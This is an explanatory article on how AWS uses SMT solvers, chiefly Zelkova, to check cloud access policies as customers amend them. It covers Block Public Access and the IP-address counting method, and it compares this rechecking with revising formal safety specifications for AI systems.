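# Automated checking of constantly changing cloud access policies, and what it shows about amending AI safety specifications

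## Access policies, solvers and the problem of a changing specification

An access policy is a set of allow and deny rules stating who may do what to which resource, and under which conditions. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, rent storage, processing power and other services over the internet, and write policies that control which people and programs can use each one. They revise these policies often because each new service they adopt may need a different configuration. A mistake in a single rule can give anyone access to private files.

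For years AWS has run logic solvers on these policies when customers change them. Access policies are therefore an unusual case of a formal text that its owners amend freely and a machine still checks with mathematical rigour after each change. Some researchers want formal guarantees for AI systems too, but such a guarantee holds only for the specification as written, and people revise specifications. How far the AWS case applies to AI depends on what changes in each case and what then needs a new proof.

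### Allow, deny and the default

AWS refuses every request unless some rule allows it. A customer grants access with an allow statement and takes it away with a deny statement. One matching deny statement outweighs any number of allow statements, and the order of the statements makes no difference. If A₁ to Aₙ are the conditions in the allow statements and D₁ to Dₘ those in the deny statements, a request succeeds exactly when

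(A₁ or … or Aₙ) and not (D₁ or … or Dₘ).

The AWS documentation page *The difference between explicit and implicit denies* gives an example policy for IAM, the AWS service that manages identities and permissions. One statement allows every IAM action whose name begins with "Get" or "List", and another denies every action whose name ends in "Report". A user under this policy can look up ordinary settings but cannot create a new policy, because no statement allows it. AWS calls this an implicit deny. The action GetOrganizationsAccessReport matches both statements, and the deny overrides the allow, so the request is refused by an explicit deny. Attaching a second policy that allows policy creation would remove the implicit deny, but attaching one that allows reports would not remove the explicit deny. More generally, a new allow statement can only widen access and a new deny statement can only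 narrow it.

The root user, the identity that owns an AWS account, is the one exception to the default because it starts with full access (AWS, 2025).

When a request arrives, AWS assembles a request context, which includes who is asking, the action, the resource, and circumstances such as the network address. An evaluation engine compares this context with the policies that apply. Several may apply at once, and they do not always combine simply. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role (an identity that users or programs can take on) in one account that tries to read a file in another account's storage. Both the role's own policy and the storage policy must allow the read. But the storage policy may name only the role's account and leave that account to pass the permission on to the role. An analyst who judged the two policies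 separately and required both to allow the request would wrongly conclude that AWS refuses it.

### What an SMT solver decides

The engine decides one request at a time, but a customer usually wants to know about all possible requests. *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning*, on Amazon's technology blog All Things Distributed, defines a storage bucket as "public" if some requests from the public get through, and "not public" if AWS denies all of them. There are far too many possible requests to establish that a bucket is "not public" by trying each one.

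An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver avoids this problem. It is a program that decides whether a logical formula over numbers, strings, bit vectors and similar data can be true. Its two definite answers are SAT, which means that some assignment of values makes the formula true, and UNSAT, which means that none does.

Take a door with a one-line rule: allow entry if level ≥ 3, where "level" is the number on a visitor's badge. The owner wants the property that nobody below level 2 gets in. A violation would be a badge that the rule admits and the property forbids, so the owner gives the solver this formula:

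level ≥ 3 and level < 2.

The answer is UNSAT, meaning that no such badge exists, so the property holds for every badge. The solver proved this for infinitely many whole numbers without trying any of them individually. In general, every allowed request satisfies a property exactly when "this request is allowed and violates the property" is UNSAT.

Suppose the owner lets the cleaners in early and amends the rule to "level ≥ 3 or hour < 6". The solver returns SAT with an example, such as level 0 at hour 5. This example is a counterexample to the property, and the owner can use it to see what went wrong.

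*Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to the field by de Moura and Bjørner, explains how two components divide the work inside the solver. One component handles pure true-or-false logic and treats "level ≥ 3" and "level < 2" as two switches with no meaning. It tries turning both on. The other component handles arithmetic, finds that no number is both at least 3 and below 2, and returns a new constraint that the two switches cannot both be on. The first component now has no settings left to try, so the answer is UNSAT. This exchange always ends because a formula contains finitely many comparisons and can produce only finitely many such constraints.

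These solvers are general-purpose tools with a long academic history. Amazon now calls one of them, the open-source cvc5, about a billion times a day for several purposes, including policy analysis, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

### Sound, complete and decidable

An analysis is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if it confirms the property whenever it holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a tool that rejected every policy would be sound, though useless.

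Some AWS customers used to write scripts that searched their policies for suspicious patterns, such as a wildcard that opens a resource to everyone. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, call such scripts helpful but unsound because they do not fully account for what the policy means. In the door example, a script that searched the rule for a low badge level would pass the cleaners' version, which contains no low badge level but admits everybody before six. To replace such guesswork, Backes and colleagues built Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a formula for SMT solvers.

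A class of questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every question in the class correctly and in finite time. Questions about what an arbitrary program will do are in general undecidable. For example, Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever stops. Policy languages avoid this problem by leaving out features of general programming languages. AWS's policy language, for instance, has no loops.

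Questions about AWS policies are decidable but still hard, because the wildcards AWS permits in names make them PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve a PSPACE-complete problem using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and every other problem solvable within such memory can be translated efficiently into it. No known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

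That is the worst case, but Amazon's engineers report that Zelkova answers nearly all real questions in a fraction of a second. When a solver runs out of time, Zelkova returns "unknown". This makes it incomplete, but it remains sound as long as nobody treats "unknown" as "safe".

### A specification that people will amend

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, and that tests alone cannot supply them. The proposed approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states formally which outcomes or behaviours are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Even a correct proof does not protect against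 a kind of harm that the specification leaves out.

The first specification is unlikely to be the last. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation, and societies revisit such decisions. They also stress how hard it is to write a formal specification that matches what its writers meant, and some mismatches will presumably show up only in use. They suggest that AI systems could help by proposing new specifications and by finding cases where two candidates differ.

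Suppose a verifier has proved that a system S satisfies a specification φ, and people then replace φ with φ′. If the amendment only relaxed the rules, so that φ implies φ′, the old proof still suffices. Otherwise the old proof does not by itself show that S satisfies φ′, and somebody has to supply a new argument. That attempt may fail because S, which was built to meet φ, violates φ′, in which case the developers must also change S. All of this currently takes a lot of work. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that strong guarantees impose a very high burden even for relatively simple properties of ordinary software, because they require highly specialised labour.

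### Four things that can change

"Changing the rules" can mean several different events, with different costs:

- The policy changes. Somebody must check the new text against the properties that it is supposed to have.
- The property changes. Every policy or program that is supposed to satisfy it needs a fresh check.
- The program or system under the rules changes, through a code edit, say, or the retraining of an AI model. Any earlier proof about it may lapse.
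- The verifier changes. The rules and the system stay as they were, but a new solver may be slower on some questions, or wrong.

The cases in the following sections differ in which of these happens.

| Case | What changes | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zelkova's checks on AWS policies | The policy | Usually the property, such as "no public access" |
| Access Analyzer, an AWS service built on Zelkova | The policy | No written property; a person judges the tool's findings |
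| New solver versions at AWS | The verifier | Policies and properties |
| Program analysis at code review at Facebook and Amazon | The program | The property |
| Cedar, a newer policy language from AWS | The policy; at times the language, and the verifier with it | The property, in most checks |
| Policies for the tool calls of AI agents | The policy, and often the AI model behind the agent | The point of enforcement |
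| Guaranteed-safe AI after an amendment | The property, in the form of the safety specification | The AI system, if it happens to comply |

An AI safety specification and an access policy play different roles in a proof, although both define what is acceptable and people amend them for similar reasons. The safety specification is the property that a system is checked against, whereas the customer's policy is the thing being checked when Zelkova tests it for public access. The speed with which AWS rechecks an edited policy is therefore only indirect evidence of how much work it would take to recheck an AI system after its safety specification is amended. A closer comparison would be a customer who changes the property and must then recheck every existing policy, but even those policies are short declarative texts, not trained neural networks.

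### Enforcing a rule and proving obedience

A second difference, which probably matters more, is that an AWS policy needs no cooperation from the software that makes the requests. The evaluation engine stands between that software and the resource, and it allows or refuses each request according to the policy. Barnett and colleagues put the rate at about one billion decisions a second. The requester might be a well-tested program, a buggy script or a thief with a stolen password, and nobody has proved anything about it. When the customer amends the policy, the engine applies the new rules to later requests, and only the claim about the policy itself may need a new proof.

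Headley, Hicks and colleagues (2024) describe the same division of labour in Cedar. Developers write access rules as Cedar policies, outside the application's code, and Cedar's engine decides whether to allow each request. Developers can then change who may do what without editing the application.

The authorization engine itself has to be correct. In a conference keynote, *Trillions of Formally Verified Authorizations a day!*, Rungta (2024) described how AWS replaced its engine with a formally verified one after months of comparison and more than a quadrillion tests. A proof that an engine applies policies correctly covers any policy the engine receives, so it still holds when customers amend their policies, as they do daily. AWS has to update the proof only when it changes the engine.

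The tools that analyse policies also need an accurate model of the engine. Barnett and colleagues wrote a separate logical model because directly translating the engine's code, which is tuned for speed, would have produced formulas too awkward for both solvers and people. They then tested the model against the real engine, whose source code is closed. A verdict from such a tool is therefore a proof about the model, and the evidence that the model matches the running service comes from tests that AWS itself carried out.

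Direct enforcement covers only what passes through the engine as a request. The engine can stop a program from reading a file, but once it has allowed the read, it can't control what the program does with the contents. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that, without a world model, an AI verifier can handle only specifications about how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, whereas people often care about the outcomes. An engine can check "No stranger may read this bucket" using the request context, but it can't check "Never give harmful advice" that way, because whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world that no single request carries. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI does allow proofs about a system's individual outputs instead of the system as a whole, which would make it more like an engine that vets each request. But if the specification concerns harm, the verifier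 still needs a world model to work out what each output would cause.

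## How Zelkova turns an access policy into a formula

Zelkova translates access policies into formulas automatically. When a policy changes, Zelkova translates the new text and runs the solvers again, so there is no handwritten proof to repair. Backes and colleagues published the translation method in 2018.

### The parts of a policy

A policy is a list of statements. Each statement has an effect (allow or deny), one or more principals (the users, accounts or services it covers), one or more actions and one or more resources. It may also have conditions, each made up of an operator, a key and a list of values. For example, a condition with the operator StringEquals, the key aws:sourceVpc and the value vpc-111bbb222 requires a request to come from that private network.

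Zelkova represents a request by the variables p, a and r, for principal, action and resource, plus further variables for the condition keys. A statement matches a request when

Zelkova turns each statement in a policy into a formula that is true when the principal p is one of the statement's principals, the action a is one of its actions, the resource r is one of its resources, and all its conditions hold.

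A condition normally holds when the request contains its key and the key's value satisfies the operator for at least one listed value. Zelkova needs a separate true-or-false variable for each key to record whether it is present, because some requests lack some keys.

The formula for the whole policy follows the same rule as AWS's engine, which allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. Each item in the policy adds roughly one comparison, so the formula is about as long as the policy.

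### Exams and answers

Backes and colleagues illustrate the translation with a university course, cs240, that keeps an exam and its answers in a storage bucket. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants ("tas") read both files. Policy Y lets everybody read everything under cs240/, except that students cannot read the answers.

| Policy | Effect | Principal | Action | Resource |
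|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | allow | students | getObject | cs240/Exam.pdf |
| X | allow | tas | getObject | cs240/Exam.pdf, cs240/Answer.pdf |
| Y | allow | `*` (anyone) | getObject | `cs240/*` |
| Y | deny | students | getObject | cs240/Answer.pdf |

The translation produces these formulas:

```
X0:  a = getObject and p = students and r = cs240/Exam.pdf
X1:  a = getObject and p = tas
     and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
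X:   X0 or X1

Y0:  a = getObject and r matches cs240/*
Y1:  a = getObject and p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf
Y:   Y0 and not Y1
```

Y0 leaves out p because the wildcard principal admits everyone.

Zelkova's basic operation tests whether one policy is less-or-equally permissive than another, meaning that the second allows every request the first allows. If X and Y are the formulas for the first and second policies, this is the claim that X implies Y. The solver looks for a request that violates this claim by satisfying "X and not Y".

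Only three kinds of request satisfy X: a student reading the exam, an assistant reading the exam, and an assistant reading the answers. All three read something under cs240/, so Y0 is true. None is a student reading the answers, so Y1 is false. Y therefore allows all three, and the solver returns UNSAT.

The reverse check, "Y and not X", returns SAT. One request that satisfies it is an assistant reading cs240/ClassRoster.pdf, a file that X doesn't cover. A more serious one is a stranger reading the answers. Y makes the bucket publicly readable and its deny statement applies only to students, so a student could presumably fetch the answers by using another AWS identity.

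Zelkova reports from these two results that X is less permissive than Y. Two UNSAT results would have meant that the policies were equivalent, and two SAT results would have meant that they were incomparable. The 2018 version gave customers only this verdict, although Backes and colleagues planned to add an example of an offending request.

### Wildcards

In the policy language, `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova translates most patterns into simple tests of what a string starts with, ends with or contains. For example, `cs2*/Exam*` becomes "starts with cs2 and contains /Exam".

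A string can pass these tests without matching the pattern. For example, "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", but `ab*bc` needs two separate b's. Zelkova therefore adds the constraint that the string is not "abc".

This method works for up to two `*` wildcards. With three, it can lose the order of the parts. The pattern `a*b*c*d` would become "starts with a, contains b, contains c and ends with d". The string "acbd" passes all four tests but does not match the pattern because its b comes after its c.

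Zelkova uses regular expressions for such patterns. These are a richer notation for sets of strings that solvers also accept but often handle more slowly. Zelkova also uses them for any pattern with a `?`, and when one condition compares a key case-sensitively and another compares the same key case-insensitively. To ignore case, it writes both forms of each letter, so "uploads" becomes `[uU][pP][lL][oO][aA][dD][sS]`.

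### Address ranges

Policies can also restrict access by network address. An address in IPv4, the older internet format, has 32 bits, which people usually write as four numbers. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains every address whose first 24 bits match those of 11.22.33.0, and 11.22.0.0/16 fixes only the first 16.

Zelkova represents the address as a bit vector, a fixed-length row of bits. It sets the bits that do not matter to zero and compares the rest. In hexadecimal notation, where two digits stand for eight bits, the conditions are:

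```
/24:  (address AND FFFFFF00) = 0B162100
/16:  (address AND FFFF0000) = 0B160000
```

The address 11.22.33.7 is 0B162107. The first mask turns it into 0B162100 and the second into 0B160000, so it satisfies both conditions. The address 11.22.99.7 satisfies only the second. Any address that satisfies the /24 condition also satisfies the /16 condition, and a solver can prove this without listing the addresses. So if a customer amends a policy from /24 to /16, Zelkova can show that the new version is more permissive.

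According to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*, Zelkova classifies a policy as "public" if it admits more than a set number of addresses. This is harder to check because SMT solvers are built to find one solution, not to count them all. The paper describes two encodings that determine whether a policy exceeds the limit with a single solver call. They took under three seconds for 99.999% of the policies in the evaluation.

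### A property written as a policy

A customer writes a property as another policy, which sets an upper bound on what any real policy may allow. Zelkova therefore needs no separate language for properties.

Suppose the university wants files to be readable only from its own private network, vpc-111bbb222. The administrator writes a bounding policy U with two allow statements. The first allows getObject, the action that reads a file, when the request comes from that network. The second allows every other action from anywhere. A policy P meets the requirement exactly when P implies U.

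The second statement is necessary because AWS refuses any request that no statement allows. Without it, U would also refuse uploads and listings, and any policy that allowed them would fail a check meant to cover only reading. The statement ensures that P can allow a request U refuses only when the request is an attempt to read a file from outside the network.

Policy Y fails this check, as the administrator would expect. Policy X names exactly the right people and files, but it also fails, because it lets students fetch the exam from any network. The administrator could fix either policy by adding the network condition to its allow statements.

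A property can also specify the minimum access a policy must allow. To check that a certain user can still perform a certain action, Zelkova tests whether a policy allowing just that request implies P. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, uses this kind of check to make sure new customers have granted it the permissions it needs. AWS also supplies ready-made properties such as "no public access", so customers don't have to write them. *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2019) describes Zelkova as the basis of S3 Block Public Access, which keeps customers from accidentally making storage buckets public.

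With this method, amending a property takes no more work than amending a policy. The administrator edits U, and Zelkova compares every existing policy with the new version. The drawback is that a property, like a policy, can only specify whether certain individual requests are allowed.

Some security questions concern chains of requests. In *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)*, Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati (2026) studied AWS IoT Core, a service that devices such as locks and sensors use to exchange messages. In their model of a smart building, information about a first-floor lock should stay within that floor's access system. But a presence sensor is allowed to receive messages from the lock, and a light bulb elsewhere is allowed to receive messages from the sensor, so information can leak from the lock to the bulb in two steps.

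To find such leaks, Ceragioli and colleagues built their own tool. For each pair of device certificates, it uses a solver to determine whether a device with one certificate can send a message that a device with the other can receive. The tool records the results as arrows in a graph, then finds the chains with an ordinary graph search, so the solver still checks only individual messages.

### What the language leaves out

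The policy language has no loops and no arrays that grow while a program runs. It can compare numbers but cannot add or multiply them. It has no operations that relate strings to numbers, so a policy cannot measure the length of a string. The facts in the request context stay fixed while the engine evaluates a request.

Because of these omissions, a policy can't express some reasonable rules. "No more than 100 downloads a day" needs a counter, and "allow the purchase if the total stays within budget" needs addition. A service could keep the count and supply it as a condition key for a policy to test. But Zelkova treats the key's value as a free variable, so its proof would cover how the policy uses the count, not whether the service counted correctly.

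Zelkova's formulas also never join two strings together and compare the result with a third. This matters because, according to Lotz, Goel and colleagues in *Solving String Constraints Using SAT*, procedures for the general theory of strings are intractable in practice. For the smaller theory that Zelkova uses, they built a solver that always reaches an answer, given enough time. It looks for a solution among short strings and raises the length limit whenever it finds none. If it still finds none at a limit beyond which no solution can exist, it returns UNSAT. Backes and colleagues criticise an older policy checker as unsound because its search also stopped at a limit, but without a guarantee that no solution lay beyond it.

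IoT policies may contain a variable for the name that a device gives when it connects, and this small extra feature can complicate the analysis. For example, a rule can use the variable to allow a device to send messages on any channel of the form name/name. No regular expression describes exactly these channels, because matching them requires remembering a first half of any length and comparing it with the second.

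Device names also create a security hole. The smart building's policy lets each bulb listen on a channel that ends in its own name, but the device itself supplies that name. An attacker who controls a bulb can name it "#", which the messaging system treats as a wildcard, and then receive messages meant for every other bulb.

Ceragioli and colleagues report that a straightforward encoding, with AWS's wildcards and the messaging system's wildcards in one formula, would take the solver hours for a single pair of certificates. They made the check practical by first trying two simplified versions of the question, which settle most real cases. For the rest, they relied on AWS's limit of eight levels in a channel's name.

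### The worst case and the usual case

Because Zelkova's problem is PSPACE-complete, some short policies could take a solver longer than any customer would wait. Backes and colleagues timed Zelkova on one million randomly chosen questions, which included both comparisons and ready-made checks. It answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, counting the time to read the policies and write out the result. At that rate, a customer who amended a property could recheck 10,000 policies one after another in under half an hour, not counting the roughly 1% that take longer.

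AWS measured this figure itself. A newer tool combines several policies and uses Zelkova for each. Barnett and colleagues, also at AWS, found in 2025 that 99% of one million analyses by this tool finished within 349 milliseconds.

Zelkova runs several solvers at once and takes the first answer. In 2018 these were Z3, a solver from Microsoft, the academic solver CVC4, and Z3Automata, an extension of Z3 that AWS wrote for regular expressions. Backes and colleagues recorded which was fastest on one million property checks that came out UNSAT and another million that came out SAT:

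| Fastest solver | UNSAT checks | SAT checks |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 965,092 | 959,543 |
| CVC4 | 34,908 | 39,932 |
| Z3Automata | 0 | 525 |

Z3Automata never finished first on the UNSAT checks because, in the experience of Backes and colleagues, UNSAT answers to these checks always come from the simple string tests. This also explains much of Zelkova's speed. If a policy covers only files that start with "cs240/" and a violation would need a file that starts with "payroll/", the solver can return UNSAT as soon as it finds that conflict, however complicated the other patterns are. To return SAT, it has to satisfy every constraint at once, including the difficult ones.

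Z3Automata's 525 wins often came on questions that the other two solvers never finished. Backes and colleagues give a small example in which neither Z3 nor CVC4 could determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. A person can see that none does, because any string that matches the first pattern starts with "ab", and the second pattern's first wildcard can absorb that extra b. Z3 and CVC4 are built for a more general class of string problems, and a tiny change in the input can turn a question they answer quickly into one they never finish.

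Z3Automata instead converts each pattern into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time and then accepts or rejects it. It can combine the automata for the two patterns into one that accepts exactly the strings that match the first pattern but not the second. If no accepting state is reachable, no such string exists. This method always gives an answer in principle, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the pattern.

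Solver performance was worse in a test on policies from Huawei Cloud, which has an access policy language and analyser similar to AWS's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *RELIA* that Z3 failed to finish within three seconds on 26% of real policies there. They attribute this to the combination of regular expressions and joined strings. In Huawei's language, a user's full name consists of an organisation, a colon and an identifier, and a policy may restrict both the whole name and its parts. The comparison with AWS is rough, because Huawei's language also has arrays and the test used one solver instead of several. Still, it suggests that AWS's figures depend on the details of its language and tools, and that policies in a similar language may not be as quick to check.

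Wang and colleagues also identified why real policies should be easier to check than the worst case. There are infinitely many strings, but a policy distinguishes between only a few kinds. Suppose it mentions identifiers that start with "fall25/" and identifiers that start with "fall25/stu". Every identifier then belongs to one of three classes: those that start with "fall25/stu", those that start with "fall25/" but continue differently, and those that do not start with "fall25/". A solver can represent these classes with the numbers 1, 2 and 3 instead of working with the strings.

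In principle, n patterns can divide strings into as many as 2ⁿ classes. Wang and colleagues examined 506 real policies from Huawei Cloud and never found more than 11 classes. Replacing strings with class numbers before calling the solvers sped up the analysis of real policies in nearly 95% of cases, by a factor of 8.21 on average.

### Whether the solvers are necessary

Even if most real policies are simple, a script that looks for known mistakes can miss a dangerous one. Backes and colleagues call such scripts unsound and give an example in which two policies let anyone send messages to a queue, under a condition that compares the source with "mytopic". The first policy uses the ordinary operator, ArnEquals, which requires a source to be present. The second adds the prefix ForAllValues, which changes the condition to "if there is a source, it is mytopic". A request with no source meets that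 condition, so the second policy opens the queue to anyone. Zelkova flags only the second policy, whereas a script that just looked for a restriction on the source would pass both.

A sceptic could reply that the script only needs an extra check for this trap. Kaushik (2022), in *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec, argued that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for this problem. Kaushik, then an undergraduate researcher at UCLA and an intern at a security start-up, had rebuilt a simplified Zelkova from the 2018 paper. He also argued that comparing policies is an awkward way to write broad specifications. The bounding policy U partly supports this, since whoever writes it has to allow everything that the property does not concern. He still encouraged his audience to adopt such tools, as long as they remembered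 that verification is only as strong as the specification.

The disagreement depends largely on how many errors a good script would miss. Backes and colleagues report how fast Zelkova is and how often AWS runs it, but not how many errors it caught that scripts missed. Their stronger argument is that a sound analysis is guaranteed to cover every request the model can represent, including ones nobody thought of. A script checks only for the errors its author knows about, and a customer cannot tell how many others remain.

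At the same conference, Jones and Gupta of the security company WithSecure presented their own solver-based tool, IAMSpy. They pointed out that AWS has over 13,000 separate permissions and at least seven mechanisms that can approve or deny an action, so a hand-written list of mistakes would have to cover a great deal. Language models are another alternative to scripts, but in an example from *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), a model asked to describe the requests a policy allows gave an imprecise answer.

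The fullest account by an AWS customer comes from Stedi, which sells software components for storing and processing data. Stedi wanted to prove that its own employees could never read customers' data. Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023), in *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, describe the system they built on Z3, with most of the encoding taken from the 2018 paper. It compares what a role may do with a set of sensitive permissions and sorts the role into one of three groups:

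- Allowed: the role has all of the sensitive permissions.
- Prohibited: the role has none of them.
- Inconclusive: the role has some of them, or the comparison is trivial because one side allows nothing at all.

In one test, Jeon and colleagues looked for roles outside the customer's control that could both read and write any file. They expected three roles to be allowed, none to be inconclusive and the rest to be prohibited. The solver found the three allowed roles, but also an inconclusive one that the people who maintained the policies had not expected, which could read every file but write none. Jeon and colleagues report that the inconclusive group has led to more improvements in Stedi's policies than the allowed or prohibited group, though this is one company's account of its own tool.

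Stedi's system is narrower than Zelkova because it ignores conditions. It translates every wildcard into a regular expression, which was simpler to program than Zelkova's mixture of methods. Jeon and colleagues timed it on 1,000 randomly generated policies. The median check took 58 milliseconds and 90% finished within 265 milliseconds, but the slowest took 12.6 seconds, and they have seen other checks take a minute or more. Extra wildcards made the times vary more. The test policies were artificial and the timings covered only the solver's comparison, so the results aren't directly comparable with AWS's, but they suggest that Zelkova benefits from using regular expressions only for the patterns that need them.

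The system also doesn't report why it marks a role inconclusive, so Stedi's employees have to guess which statement is responsible, change it and run the check again.

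## Checking a policy change before it takes effect

Zelkova is fast enough for AWS to run it while a customer is changing a policy, before the new version takes effect. Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, uses it to block any policy that would open a storage bucket to the public. IAM Access Analyzer, a service that helps customers review permissions, can show whether an edited policy allows anything that the old version did not, but it leaves the customer to decide whether to make the change.

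### Who counts as the public

When a customer attaches or edits a bucket policy, S3's Block Public Access feature calls Zelkova and waits for the result. If the policy allows public access, S3 rejects the entire update, including any harmless statements in it. According to AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access*, new buckets have had the feature switched on by default since April 2023.

AWS wanted customers to be able to turn the feature on with one click, so the check can't require them to list whom they trust. It infers this from the policy and then tests whether the policy gives anyone else access. If every condition in a policy counted as a sign of trust, this test would be circular, so AWS counts only conditions on things that somebody owns and controls. A customer can trust account 111122223333, but can't sensibly trust everyone whose first name is Andrew, because nobody controls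 who uses that name.

AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* gives the full rule. S3 treats a policy as public unless it restricts access to fixed values of certain kinds, such as particular users, accounts, private networks or blocks of internet addresses. A value with a wildcard does not normally qualify. For example, a policy that admits requests from the network `vpc-91237329` is not public, but one that admits requests from `vpc-*` is, because the names of other customers' private networks also match that pattern.

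A policy can have many conditions and still be public. In one of AWS's examples, the requester must be a user named Alice who has a "finance" tag, belongs to some organisation, logs in with two factors, uses a secure connection and comes from the address 10.20.30.40 in a private network. A stranger can meet all these conditions by opening an AWS account, creating a user named Alice and setting up the rest to match. By contrast, a policy that admits every member of one named organisation is not public, even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users.

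*Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook et al., 2020) formally defines this property and calls it Trust Safety. An SMT solver can prove that a policy has it by returning UNSAT for the formula "this policy allows a request from somebody untrusted". That problem is PSPACE-complete, so the tool avoids calling the solver when it can. It first reduces the policy to the part that could give access to untrusted parties, which is usually enough to show that the policy is safe.

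The solver is still necessary when statements interact. For example, one statement may allow everybody to read a bucket while another denies everybody outside a certain organisation. The first statement alone would make the policy public, but together they admit only members of that organisation. Bouchet and colleagues, all Amazon employees, reported that the tool was analysing millions of policies a day.

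### What "not public" leaves open

A policy that passes this check can still be wrong. If a customer mistypes an account number, the check treats whoever owns the account with that number as trusted. The check also covers only permissions attached directly to S3 resources, and AWS advises customers to inspect the policies on their roles and encryption keys separately. Cloud Security Alliance's *Building a Secure Amazon S3 Bucket* warns that people often wrongly assume that turning on the feature makes them safe.

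Someone who can edit a bucket's policy may also be able to turn off the check, because the policy can grant permission to change the bucket's Block Public Access settings. That person could amend the policy to grant themselves this permission, turn off the check, and then amend the policy again to open the bucket to everyone. AWS therefore recommends turning on Block Public Access for the whole account, so that it still applies if someone changes the bucket's settings.

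A change to S3 itself could also cause a policy to grant public access. If a policy allows everyone to perform an action that S3 does not support, it gives nobody access today. Block Public Access still classes the policy as public, because S3 might support the action later.

Rejecting new policies does not affect public policies already in force. For these, AWS has a separate setting, RestrictPublicBuckets, which allows only AWS's own services and authorised users in the owner's account to access the bucket, without changing the policy's text. The restriction applies to the whole policy, regardless of which statement made it public. If a policy shares a bucket with a partner's account and somebody adds a statement that admits everyone, the partner loses access until the owner removes the added statement.

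### When the solvers run out of time

Zelkova has three seconds to answer a Block Public Access query. If none of its solvers has finished by then, AWS treats the policy as public, which keeps the check sound.

This causes problems for customers whose policies are harmless but hard to analyse. S3 refuses their edits, and they presumably have to rewrite the policy until a solver can handle it. With RestrictPublicBuckets on, a timeout can also cut off people in other accounts who are supposed to have access. This can happen even to a customer who has changed nothing, if AWS installs a new solver version that is slower on that customer's policy.

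This rule is practical for AWS because timeouts are rare. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* describes a test on 700,000 policies in which the better of two methods timed out on seven. If timeouts were as common as in Wang and colleagues' test on Huawei Cloud policies, S3 would refuse about one edit in four, and many customers would probably turn the feature off.

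### Changing the definition of "public"

AWS later had to amend the property itself. The original definition depended only on whether somebody trusted controlled the access, not on how many people the policy admitted. This did not work for internet addresses. One company may own a whole /8 block, which contains 16,777,216 addresses, and may reasonably trust all of them. But a policy can list hundreds of such blocks, and 256 of them together admit every IPv4 address, even though each block is a fixed value.

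After talking to customers, AWS decided to treat a policy as public if it admits more than 2²⁴ IP addresses, not counting access by other trusted parties. This limit is a compromise that lets some mistakes through. If a customer means to admit 19.0.0.0/8 but types 18.0.0.0/8, the policy passes the check even though it opens the bucket to 16.7 million wrong addresses.

No single request can violate the new definition, so it is difficult for an SMT solver to check and a bounding policy can't express it. Quacky, an academic tool that counts the requests a policy allows, took over 100 seconds on average even for simple policies.

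*Projective model counting* avoids counting addresses one by one. It groups together addresses that the policy treats identically, then asks about one address from each group. In a simplified version of the paper's example, a policy has three statements:

- Allow a user named Alice to connect from 14.0.0.0/7, which covers all addresses that start with 14 or 15.
- Allow a user named Bob to connect from 20.0.0.0/7, which covers all addresses that start with 20 or 21.
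- Deny everyone who connects from 14.0.0.0/8, which covers all addresses that start with 14.

The usernames do not make the policy safe, since anyone can create a user called Alice or Bob. The address ranges divide the relevant addresses into three groups:

| Group | Number of addresses | Does the policy allow any request from it? | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | No | 0 |
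| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | Yes, from Alice | 16,777,216 |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | Yes, from Bob | 33,554,432 |

The total is 50,331,648, which is over the limit, so the policy is public. Zelkova combines the three questions and the addition into one formula, so a single solver call can determine whether the policy is public.

This shortcut works because the policy language doesn't let a condition on the address mention any other part of the request. So if the policy allows a request from 15.0.0.0, it also allows the same request from every other address in that group. A condition that compared the address with the username, for example, could treat every address differently. The groups are easy to compute because, for any two address blocks, either one contains the other or they have no addresses in common.

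One of Zelkova's solvers, NFA2SAT, does not support arithmetic, so the paper also gives a formula without any. Before it calls the solvers, Zelkova works out the smallest combinations of groups that exceed the limit. In the example, the 20.0.0.0/7 group exceeds it alone, and the other two groups exceed it together. The formula then needs only "and" and "or":

```
allowed from 20.0.0.0
or (allowed from 14.0.0.0 and allowed from 15.0.0.0)
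```

Both methods could in principle be slow, because the number of groups can grow exponentially with the size of the policy. But in the test on 700,000 policies with address conditions, the average was 1.1 groups and the maximum was nine. Each method took eight milliseconds on average. The version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies, and the version without it timed out on seven of those and no others. NFA2SAT was the fastest solver on 105,948 policies.

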